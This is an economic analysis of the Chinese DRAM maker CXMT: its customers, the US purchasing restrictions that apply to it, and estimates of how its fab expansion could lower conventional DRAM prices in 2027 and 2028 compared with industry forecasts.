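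Wang and colleagues think CXMT can count on demand at home in a way the South Korean makers never could. That makes it less likely to need foreign customers, even in a mild downturn.

### Foreign PC makers, Apple and Tesla

HP, Asus and Acer have started using CXMT's DRAM in a few notebook models. Many large PC makers finished testing and approving it around the middle of 2026, according to TrendForce's summary of a Nikkei report. But in August they were getting only limited volumes and found it hard to secure any beyond that quarter. Because they have already approved the DRAM, they can order more in later years as soon as CXMT has chips to spare.

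Apple tested CXMT's DRAM in iPhones and MacBooks, according to Lee (2026) in *Apple tests CXMT memory chips as shortage, price pressures persist*. Li (2026), in *Apple tests CXMT DRAM, thrusting China's memory champion into AI spotlight*, reports that the tests were for devices Apple sells in China. No supply deal had been announced by August.

Apple wanted a discount from CXMT, but CXMT reportedly asked for at least as much as Samsung and SK hynix were quoting (TechNode, *Apple’s Talks with China’s CXMT Hit a Price Hurdle*, 2026). CXMT could hold out because it had orders from Huawei and Xiaomi. This is the clearest sign that CXMT doesn't need to undercut its rivals, since few phone makers can offer larger orders than Apple.

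Apple also faces political obstacles. Lee (2026), in *Apple reportedly seeks CXMT approval to secure DRAM supply amid memory crunch*, reports that Apple has lobbied the Trump administration for permission to buy from CXMT. Members of Congress from both parties have urged the Commerce Department to refuse and Apple not to buy from the company. Even if Washington agreed, Chinese phone makers would get CXMT's chips first, according to Zafar (2026) in *Apple's Bid to Source Memory From China's CXMT May Collapse*.

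Less is known about Tesla. In October, Li named it alongside Apple as a US company looking for alternative DRAM suppliers, but that does not show that Tesla has placed an order.

### CXMT's long-term agreements

CXMT's largest known long-term agreement is with Tencent. Three people told Reuters it was worth more than 20 billion yuan, or about $3 billion, and covered server DRAM, according to The Standard's *China's CXMT wins 20 billion yuan memory supply deal with Tencent* (2026). Two said it would run for up to three years, and the third said up to five. Neither company has confirmed the deal.

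The 20 billion yuan Tencent deal is small for CXMT. Spread over three years, it is about 6.7 billion yuan a year, or 1.4% of what CXMT would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. Spread over five years, it is 0.8%. Micron's long-term agreements are together worth about 50 times as much.

Reuters' sources said that CXMT was discussing similar deals with other Chinese internet companies. It is unclear how many it has signed. According to *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* (Zhang, 2026), CXMT's chief executive said the company had signed agreements with several major customers, but Chinese reports of the same briefing use the word 协商, which means "negotiated" or "discussed". CXMT has not disclosed the volumes or prices.

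The known contracts therefore commit only a small part of CXMT's output, but foreign buyers can get little of the rest because Chinese customers already buy nearly everything CXMT makes. If those customers turn their current orders into three-to-five-year agreements, foreign companies may have to wait for new fabs.

### What US law forbids

The broadest US restriction on buying Chinese memory is section 5949 of the defence authorisation act for 2023. It bars federal agencies from buying electronic products and services that include chips from CXMT, YMTC or SMIC, a Chinese maker of processors and other logic chips. The ban takes effect on December 23, 2027, according to Inside Government Contracts' *FAR Council Issues Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026).

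The FAR Council, which writes the US government's purchasing rules, proposed the details in February 2026 and took comments until April 20. Its *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) would apply to commercial goods and even to very small purchases. It would also cover commercial IT services, which could affect cloud companies that sell computing to the government. Suppliers would have to investigate where their chips come from, certify that their products comply, and report any banned chip within 72 hours of finding it.

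The proposal has several exceptions:

- Agencies may keep equipment they bought before the ban and continue to buy spare parts for it.
- Commercial products with no alternative source are exempt until December 23, 2028.
- The head of an agency may waive the ban for up to two years at a time if no compliant product is available at a reasonable price and the waiver would not harm national security.

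The last exception could matter if the shortage continues into 2028, although the FAR Council describes waivers as a bridge to compliance.

Section 5949 does not stop private companies from buying CXMT's memory for their own use or for products they sell to other customers, but some may find it simpler to avoid CXMT altogether. PC makers often use memory from several suppliers in the same model, so a company that sells laptops to both agencies and the public would have to track which chips are in each machine or make a separate version for the government. The FAR Council estimates the rule would cost businesses and other non-government parties $489 million in its first year.

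The Pentagon also keeps the Section 1260H list of companies it believes have ties to China's military. It added CXMT in January 2025 and kept it on the list after a review in June 2026, according to Evertiq's *CXMT sues Pentagon over ‘Chinese military company’ designation* (2026). YMTC is also listed, TechNews reports. Since June 30, 2026, listed companies have been unable to win US defence contracts, according to Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026). The ban has little effect on CXMT, which hardly sells to the US military, but being on the list may put off other American customers.

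CXMT sued the Pentagon on August 28 to get off the list. A Shanghai lawyer said the case would test whether broad ties to China's industry ministry or state-asset regulator are enough to justify a listing, according to *CXMT joins growing list of Chinese tech firms suing US Pentagon* (2026). Judges have recently been willing to examine the government's evidence in similar cases. Even if CXMT wins, section 5949 will still apply, because Congress named the company in the law.

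### How companies that avoid Chinese chips can still gain

CXMT can ease the shortage for American buyers without selling them anything. Suppose a Chinese cloud company buys memory from both CXMT and Samsung, while an American one buys only from Samsung. If CXMT makes more memory and the Chinese company uses it to replace some of Samsung's, Samsung has more left to sell to the American company.

| Sales | Before | After |
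|---|---|---|
| CXMT to the Chinese company | 40 | 60 |
| Samsung to the Chinese company | 50 | 30 |
| Samsung to the American company | 50 | 70 |

The Chinese company has 90 units in both cases, and the American company gets 20 more. Something like this is already happening on a small scale. An AI server company in Shenzhen that used to buy its memory from Micron told Yicai that it was buying significantly more from CXMT this year, which may leave more of Micron's output for others.

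In a shortage, the Chinese company may want more memory than it can get. If it takes the extra 20 units but gives up only 10 of Samsung's, the American company gains 10. If it gives up none, the American company gains nothing, but it may still be better off than it would have been without CXMT's expansion, when the Chinese company would have competed harder for Samsung's chips. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were seeking more memory from Samsung and SK hynix in early 2026 while also negotiating with Chinese makers, according to SMM's *Alibaba, Tencent, and ByteDance Turn to Domestic Suppliers* (2026).

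Only additional output helps in this way. If CXMT diverted existing chips from Xiaomi to Apple, Xiaomi would need more from Samsung and Apple would need less, so the supply left for everyone else would stay the same. For the same reason, rules about who may buy from CXMT have little effect on the world's supply as long as CXMT can sell all its chips to other buyers.

The released chips also have to be useful to other buyers. Server modules that a Chinese cloud company no longer needs can go straight to an American cloud company, but phone memory (LPDDR) can't. Samsung would first have to switch some production from LPDDR to server DRAM, which takes months. Chinese companies with take-or-pay contracts may have to keep buying foreign memory until those contracts end.

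This indirect route works only while Chinese companies still buy conventional DRAM from foreign makers. If CXMT replaced all of those purchases, it would have to export any further output, and foreign restrictions on its chips would matter much more.

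## Would new Chinese fabs lower prices, by how much and when?

New Chinese fabs should make conventional DRAM cheaper than it would be without them. A rough calculation puts the price about 7% lower in 2027 and 9% lower in 2028, although the plausible range is wide. A reduction of that size would not bring prices below today's while demand keeps growing. Most forecasters who expect prices to fall from today's level expect it to happen in 2028, when the large makers' own new fabs will be supplying chips and cloud companies may be spending more cautiously.

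### Kau, Kyung and SemiAnalysis

Charles Kau, the former Nanya president who spoke of ten new CXMT fabs, expects them to put pressure on contract prices. According to EconoTimes, he thinks this could happen before CXMT catches up with Samsung, SK hynix and Micron in technology. He calls it a medium-term risk and does not predict an imminent fall in consumer prices.

This view has good support. A buyer whose servers work with CXMT's modules has little reason to care which process node they come from. CXMT also accounts for most of the expected growth in conventional DRAM wafers through 2027. Its margins leave ample room for discounts, since it could have halved its prices in the third quarter of 2026 and still had a gross margin of 79%. The weak point is the ten fabs, since only a few are known to exist or be under construction. Kau has also seen CXMT's expansion as a rival, having run a company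 that competes with it in older types of DRAM.

Kyung Kye-hyun, who once ran Samsung's chip division, gives an earlier date. He said in a May 2026 talk at South Korea's National Academy of Engineering that a surge in Chinese output could bring memory prices down in the second half of 2027 or the first half of 2028. The forecast depends on the Chinese investments succeeding, according to Wccftech's *Ex-Samsung Chip Boss Says China’s DRAM Blitz Could Crush The 414% DDR5*. Kyung still advises Samsung, according to SamMobile (2026). Samsung gains nothing when its customers expect lower prices, so his forecast is more credible than a rival's would be.

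The figure behind Kyung's forecast is harder to accept. Outlook Respawn's *Chinese DRAM Expansion Could Lower Memory Prices by 2027* (2026) reports that Kyung cited market research putting the world's memory capacity at 6 million wafers a month by the second half of 2027. SemiAnalysis's forecasts for the four leading DRAM makers total only 2.3 million at the end of that year, so flash would have to supply most of the rest. But YMTC makes 16% of the world's flash bits with about 200,000 wafers a month. If other makers get as many bits from each wafer, the world's flash capacity is about 1.25 million wafers a month, and DRAM and flash together would come to around 3.6 million.

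SemiAnalysis disagrees with Kyung about timing. In June 2026 Wang and colleagues wrote that concerns about Chinese supply were "likely overplayed at least for the next two years". They expect a shortage in the low to mid-teens percent in 2027, even after including CXMT's new wafers and assuming that fabs run almost full. They see little chance of a sudden acceleration because fabs take so long to build. They also point out that CXMT, like its rivals, profits from high prices and does not want to end them.

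SemiAnalysis sells its memory forecasts to investors and takes credit for predicting the shortage, so it has a reputation to defend. But its argument is the best documented of the three because it includes yearly wafer additions for every large maker. Kau's and Kyung's views are known only from short news reports, and the English accounts of Kyung's talk largely repeat one another.

Kau and SemiAnalysis could both be right, because Kau gives no date and SemiAnalysis's two-year period ends in mid-2028. Kyung's later date, the first half of 2028, is also consistent with SemiAnalysis. Only a price drop in the second half of 2027 would contradict SemiAnalysis. That would require a much smaller shortage than SemiAnalysis expects, and TrendForce's estimate for 2026 suggests the shortage may be much smaller.

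### What forecasters expect in 2027 and 2028

TrendForce expects conventional DRAM prices to keep rising through 2027, but more slowly as the year goes on. At a presentation in Seoul on November 18, it forecast increases of 5–10% in the first quarter, 3–8% in the second and 0–5% in each of the last two, EconoTimes reports. That would leave prices 8–31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. A week later, TrendForce described prices in the second half of 2027 as flat, the low end of its earlier forecast for those quarters, according to IT之家.

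In its central scenario, TrendForce expects the first broad fall in DRAM prices in the first quarter of 2028, according to GeekRadar's *Why SSD flash could get cheaper a year before RAM does* (2026). すまほん!!'s *メモリ価格高騰、2027年後半以降終了か？* (2026) reports that the fall would reach every type of DRAM. The fall depends on server shipments growing more slowly while supply keeps increasing. TrendForce badly underestimated prices in late 2025, so its forecast for more than a year away deserves some caution.

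Counterpoint also expects prices to fall in 2028. Its research director, Kang Kyung-soo, told a conference in Seoul in October that DRAM and flash prices could drop by 20–30% that year. 황 (2026), in *2028년 메모리 공급 늘지만 빅테크 구매 여력 줄어*, reports that Kang expects new output from SK hynix and Micron starting in 2027, followed by Samsung and CXMT in 2028. Kang thinks the drop would be a return to normal prices as makers send more memory to phones and cars, and does not foresee a glut. In October Kang expected prices to settle from the fourth quarter of 2026, but by November Counterpoint had moved that forecast to around the middle of 2027.

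DRAM makers expect the shortage to last until at least 2029. SK hynix gives the latest date, 2030, but its chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, said in August that nobody knows exactly, according to Borecraft's *SK hynix CEO says the memory shortage runs* (2026). *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim* (Morales, 2026) contrasts such statements with TrendForce's forecast.

| Forecaster | 2027 | 2028 | Interest |
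|---|---|---|---|
| TrendForce | slowing price rises, then flat | first broad fall in the first quarter | sells market research |
| Counterpoint | prices stable from around midyear | prices down 20–30% | sells market research |
| SemiAnalysis | larger shortage than in 2026 | shortage possibly continues | sells forecasts to investors |
| Samsung | shortage | shortage | sells DRAM |
| SK hynix | shortage | shortage, lasting through 2030 | sells DRAM |
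| Micron | demand exceeds supply | demand exceeds supply | sells DRAM |

A 20–30% fall in 2028 might only undo the increases of 2027. If prices rise by 8–31% in 2027, as TrendForce expects, and then fall by 20–30%, they will end 2028 between 24% below and 5% above their level at the end of 2026. Even at the low end of that range, conventional DRAM would cost more than four times what it did in mid-2025.

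Many large buyers would not benefit from such a fall. Micron's largest agreements cap prices at the market level of the second quarter of 2026. On TrendForce's forecasts, the market price will be 34–78% above that level at the end of 2027. A customer paying the capped price would save money only if the market price then fell by more than 26–44%.

These forecasts already include the output that TrendForce, Counterpoint and SemiAnalysis expect from CXMT. Estimating the effect of the Chinese fabs therefore means comparing the forecasts with a scenario in which CXMT had stopped growing.

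### How much memory CXMT's expansion adds

This estimate compares CXMT's growth as forecast by SemiAnalysis with a scenario in which it stopped expanding at the end of 2025, when it had capacity for about 265,000 wafers a month and used 5,000 of them for HBM. The table shows CXMT's average monthly wafer starts, allowing for the three months each wafer spends in the fab and assuming that capacity grows steadily during each year.

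| CXMT's wafers per month | For output in 2027 | For output in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| All DRAM | 367,000 | 440,000 |
| HBM | 36,000 | 67,000 |
| Conventional DRAM | 331,000 | 373,000 |
| Conventional DRAM without the expansion | 260,000 | 260,000 |
| Conventional wafers due to the expansion | 71,000 | 113,000 |

The next step is to turn these wafers into a share of the world's supply. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to ship 12% of all DRAM bits in 2027. About a tenth of the world's bits are HBM, and CXMT makes hardly any of those, so it would have about 13% of conventional DRAM. The expansion accounts for 71,000 of its 331,000 conventional wafers:

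13% × 71 ÷ 331 ≈ 2.8% of world supply

Without the expansion, supply would be 97.2 instead of 100. The new wafers therefore raise it by 2.8 ÷ 97.2, or about 3%.

For 2028, the calculation assumes that CXMT's share stays at 13%, because SemiAnalysis expects the company's share of the world's wafers to be about the same in both years. This makes the addition about 4%. *3万亿长鑫，“第四把椅子”能坐多久？* (袁振商业笔记, 2026) gives CXMT 11% of the world's shipments in 2028, which would make the addition just under 4%.

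About a fifth of the addition for 2028 was already reaching customers in the third quarter of 2026, so current prices reflect that part.

### What the extra memory does to prices

The elasticity formula turns extra supply into a price change, but nobody knows the right elasticity for DRAM today, so the table's figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. They use three values for demand and supply elasticity combined. The low value, 0.15, describes a market in which buyers and makers can hardly adjust, as in the past year. The middle value, 0.4, is the one used in the earlier examples. The high value, 1.6, assumes that buyers have had several years to redesign products and makers to change their plans.

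| Combined elasticity | Price of conventional DRAM in 2027, compared with no expansion | The same in 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (low) | −18% | −23% |
| 0.4 (middle) | −7% | −9% |
| 1.6 (high) | −2% | −2% |

The low value is more plausible for 2027 than for 2028, because by 2028 phone and PC makers will have had more than two years to design around expensive memory, and the large DRAM makers will have had time to adjust their plans. This suggests an effect of 2–9% in 2028, and 23% looks like an extreme.

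None of these results means that prices will be lower than today. TrendForce forecasts that prices will rise 8–31% during 2027. Using the middle value, they would rise roughly 16–41% without CXMT's expansion.

The expansion also explains little of the 20–30% fall in price that Counterpoint expects in 2028. CXMT's contribution grows only from 3% of supply in 2027 to 4% in 2028. At the middle value, that extra 1% lowers the price by 2 or 3 percentage points. The large makers matter far more in 2028 because, if they keep HBM at 30% of their wafers, they will add about 220,000 conventional wafers a month during the year, six times as many as CXMT.

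The saving would be small for AI hardware. The conventional DRAM in a Vera Rubin rack costs about $586,000 in the rack's reduced configuration, so a 9% lower price would save about $53,000, or 0.7% of a $7.8 million rack. An ordinary server with $49,000 worth of memory chips would cost about $4,400 less, a much larger share of its total cost.

If YMTC made 25,000 DRAM wafers a month throughout 2028, with the same output per wafer as CXMT, it would raise the world's supply of conventional DRAM by almost 1%. At the middle value, this would lower the price by about another 2%. YMTC's customers would have to approve its DRAM first.

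### Late fabs, more HBM and cuts by rivals

Four changes to the assumptions show how much the 2028 result depends on them.

| What happens | Extra supply in 2028 | Low elasticity | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT expands as forecast | 4% | −23% | −9% | −2% |
| Its new capacity arrives a year late | 2.5% | −15% | −6% | −2% |
| It uses twice as many wafers for HBM | 1.5% | −9% | −4% | −1% |
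| The large makers cancel out half of the addition | 2% | −12% | −5% | −1% |
| It makes almost no HBM | 6.5% | −34% | −15% | −4% |

In the delayed case, CXMT installs everything it planned for after 2026 a year late. This could happen if Congress passed the MATCH Act or if Chinese toolmakers could not deliver. The delay would have little effect on 2027 output, because most of it comes from tools that will already be installed. In 2028, the delay would remove more than a third of the extra memory. People in the industry told TechNews that the real effect would also depend on yields and demand for finished products.

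CXMT's choice between HBM and conventional DRAM makes an even bigger difference. If it used twice as many wafers for HBM as SemiAnalysis expects, its expansion would add less than half as much conventional DRAM. CXMT could also put off HBM altogether, since conventional DRAM is more profitable for it. Its expansion would then lower the price of conventional DRAM by 15% at the middle value. Pressure from the Chinese government to make HBM for domestic AI chips would therefore keep server memory more expensive for everyone else.

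Much larger effects are possible only later. TechNews reports that Citrini thinks China could become the second-largest DRAM-producing country within a few years, provided its makers can get the tools. If CXMT reached 950,000 wafers a month in 2030, as Citrini projects, it might raise the world's supply of conventional DRAM by about 15%. The price would then be 29% lower with the middle elasticity and 8% lower with the high one. The high elasticity is more appropriate here because other makers would have years to cancel fabs.

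### How the three large makers might respond

Samsung, SK hynix and Micron could cancel out half of CXMT's addition by cutting their conventional DRAM output by about 2%, or roughly 30,000 of 1.33 million wafers a month. They could do this without shutting anything down, by leaving part of a new cleanroom empty or moving the wafers to HBM.

Some evidence suggests that Samsung and SK hynix would rather protect prices than market share. TrendForce's *Memory Price Rally May Run Past 2028* (2025), citing the Korean newspaper Hankyung, reports that both companies told investment banks in late 2025 that they were wary of expanding aggressively. They became less cautious as prices rose for another year, and both have since brought forward several fabs. But they are building cleanrooms faster than they fill them, so they can still hold back supply to protect prices.

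A maker that cuts output alone sells less memory, while its rivals also get the higher price. Suppose Samsung, with 38% of the market, removed 2% of the world's supply by selling about 5% less memory. At the middle elasticity, the price would rise by 5%, so Samsung's revenue would hardly change, while SK hynix's and Micron's would rise by 5%. At the high elasticity, the price would rise by only about 1%, and Samsung would lose 4% of its revenue. Each company would therefore prefer the others to cut, and they cannot legally agree to cut together.

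The makers' long-term agreements also oblige them to deliver fixed volumes. They are therefore unlikely to cut output deliberately in 2027, when they can sell everything they produce. In 2028 they are more likely to install tools slowly than to idle lines already running.

The three companies could also try to win a price war. TechInsights expects them to generate $1.3 trillion in free cash flow from DRAM between 2026 and 2028, enough to build many fabs. Their costs are lower than CXMT's, so they would still profit at prices that made CXMT lose money. But a price war would cost them far more than it would cost CXMT, because they sell about nine times as much memory. It also might not drive CXMT out, since CXMT has large profits to draw on and its state investors supported it through almost a decade of losses. The three companies would probably lose less money by accepting a fourth large maker.

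### Could cheaper server DRAM lower HBM prices?

CXMT's own HBM will have almost no direct effect on what NVIDIA or Google pays. They have no reason to buy it, and Samsung and SK hynix have already sent customers samples of HBM4E, as 袁振商业笔记 notes. SemiAnalysis estimates that HBM supply will fall 6% short of demand in 2026 and 9% short in 2027, according to 华尔街见闻.

New Chinese fabs could affect HBM prices only through the wafer capacity that HBM shares with conventional DRAM. If CXMT's extra output made server DRAM less profitable, the large makers could move wafers to HBM, which would put downward pressure on HBM prices at the next yearly negotiation.

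Conventional DRAM would have to become much cheaper before makers could earn more revenue per wafer by switching to HBM. If a wafer provides three times as many bits of conventional DRAM as of HBM, then HBM at $4 per gigabit earns as much per wafer as conventional DRAM at $1.33. The contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip was $3 per gigabit in September 2026, so it would have to fall by 56%. From Counterpoint's average price of $1.90, the necessary fall is 30%. Because stacking adds to the cost of HBM, conventional prices would have to fall even further before switching became more profitable. CXMT's expansion alone will not cause such a fall, although a general slump in 2028 might.

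TechInsights found HBM selling for nearly the same price per bit as conventional DRAM in the second quarter of 2026, even though it costs about three times as much to make. It expects HBM's premium to grow through the end of the decade. Makers could earn much more by using their HBM wafers elsewhere, so they would probably try to restore their HBM margins before passing on any savings.

The large makers could also move wafers to HBM for other reasons, such as keeping NVIDIA supplied so it can keep selling AI systems. CXMT's expansion would then help by supplying the customers they stop serving. Its 113,000 extra conventional wafers in 2028 provide about as many bits as 60,000 of the large makers' wafers. If those makers moved 60,000 wafers a month to HBM, they could raise their HBM output by about a tenth from its level at the end of 2027. The Chinese fabs would then benefit buyers by increasing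 the supply of HBM, but conventional DRAM would cost no less than if CXMT had never expanded.

Most HBM for 2027 is already sold, so lower prices could first appear in contracts for 2028. Even if HBM prices fell by the full 9% from $4 per gigabit, the memory for one Rubin GPU would cost only about $830 less, or 1.5% of what NVIDIA reportedly charges for the GPU.

### Weaker AI spending as a rival cause

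A slowdown in AI spending could lower prices much faster than new fabs. TrendForce estimates that server modules make up about 42% of the DRAM bits the world buys. If buyers ordered 10% fewer of them, total DRAM demand would fall by about 4%. At the middle elasticity, that would lower the price by about 10%, as much as three years of expansion at CXMT would. Cloud companies could cut their orders that much in one quarter, especially if they have inventory to use up. They would probably need less HBM as well, a market Chinese fabs can hardly affect.

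Cloud companies have less money to spare than they used to. 황 reports Kang's estimate that capital expenditure now takes more than 80% of the cash their operations bring in, up from 50% or less in the past. For Microsoft the figure is 96%. Kang thinks the growth in spending could slow in 2027 and come close to zero in 2028. TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027* (2026) notes that some cloud companies have already reported negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more cash than they take in. TrendForce calls their response to expensive memory a key uncertainty for 2027.

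Investors have become more doubtful too. AI shares fell sharply in autumn 2026, and Reuters reported in November that investors were worried about financing and the returns on AI spending. Lower share prices do not cancel orders by themselves. They matter most to smaller cloud companies, which depend on outside money to buy servers, while the largest companies can keep spending for longer.

Kyung, who predicted a surge in Chinese supply, warned of this danger in the same talk. Demand for memory could decline after 2028 if AI investments don't earn enough, and PC Gamer's *Former Samsung boss predicts the memory crisis could be over* raises the prospect of a huge glut. In that case, new fabs in China, South Korea and the United States would be increasing output as orders fell. If demand dropped 4% as CXMT's extra 4% of supply arrived, the price would be about 19% lower at the middle elasticity.

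Fixed budgets could also reduce the effect of new fabs on prices. A cloud company with a fixed sum for memory buys about 11% more when the price falls by 10%, which is a demand elasticity of 1. If all buyers behaved this way and the supply elasticity were 0.1, CXMT's expansion would lower the 2028 price by only about 3.5%.

If prices fall in 2028, the pattern of sales should help identify the cause. Extra supply from CXMT would probably lower prices first for phone and PC memory and for Chinese buyers, while the total amount of memory sold kept growing. A cut in AI spending would first reduce orders for server modules and HBM, and makers' inventories would rise even if no new fab had opened. The effect of the large makers' own fabs will be the hardest to distinguish from that of CXMT's, because both will be adding conventional DRAM in the same months.
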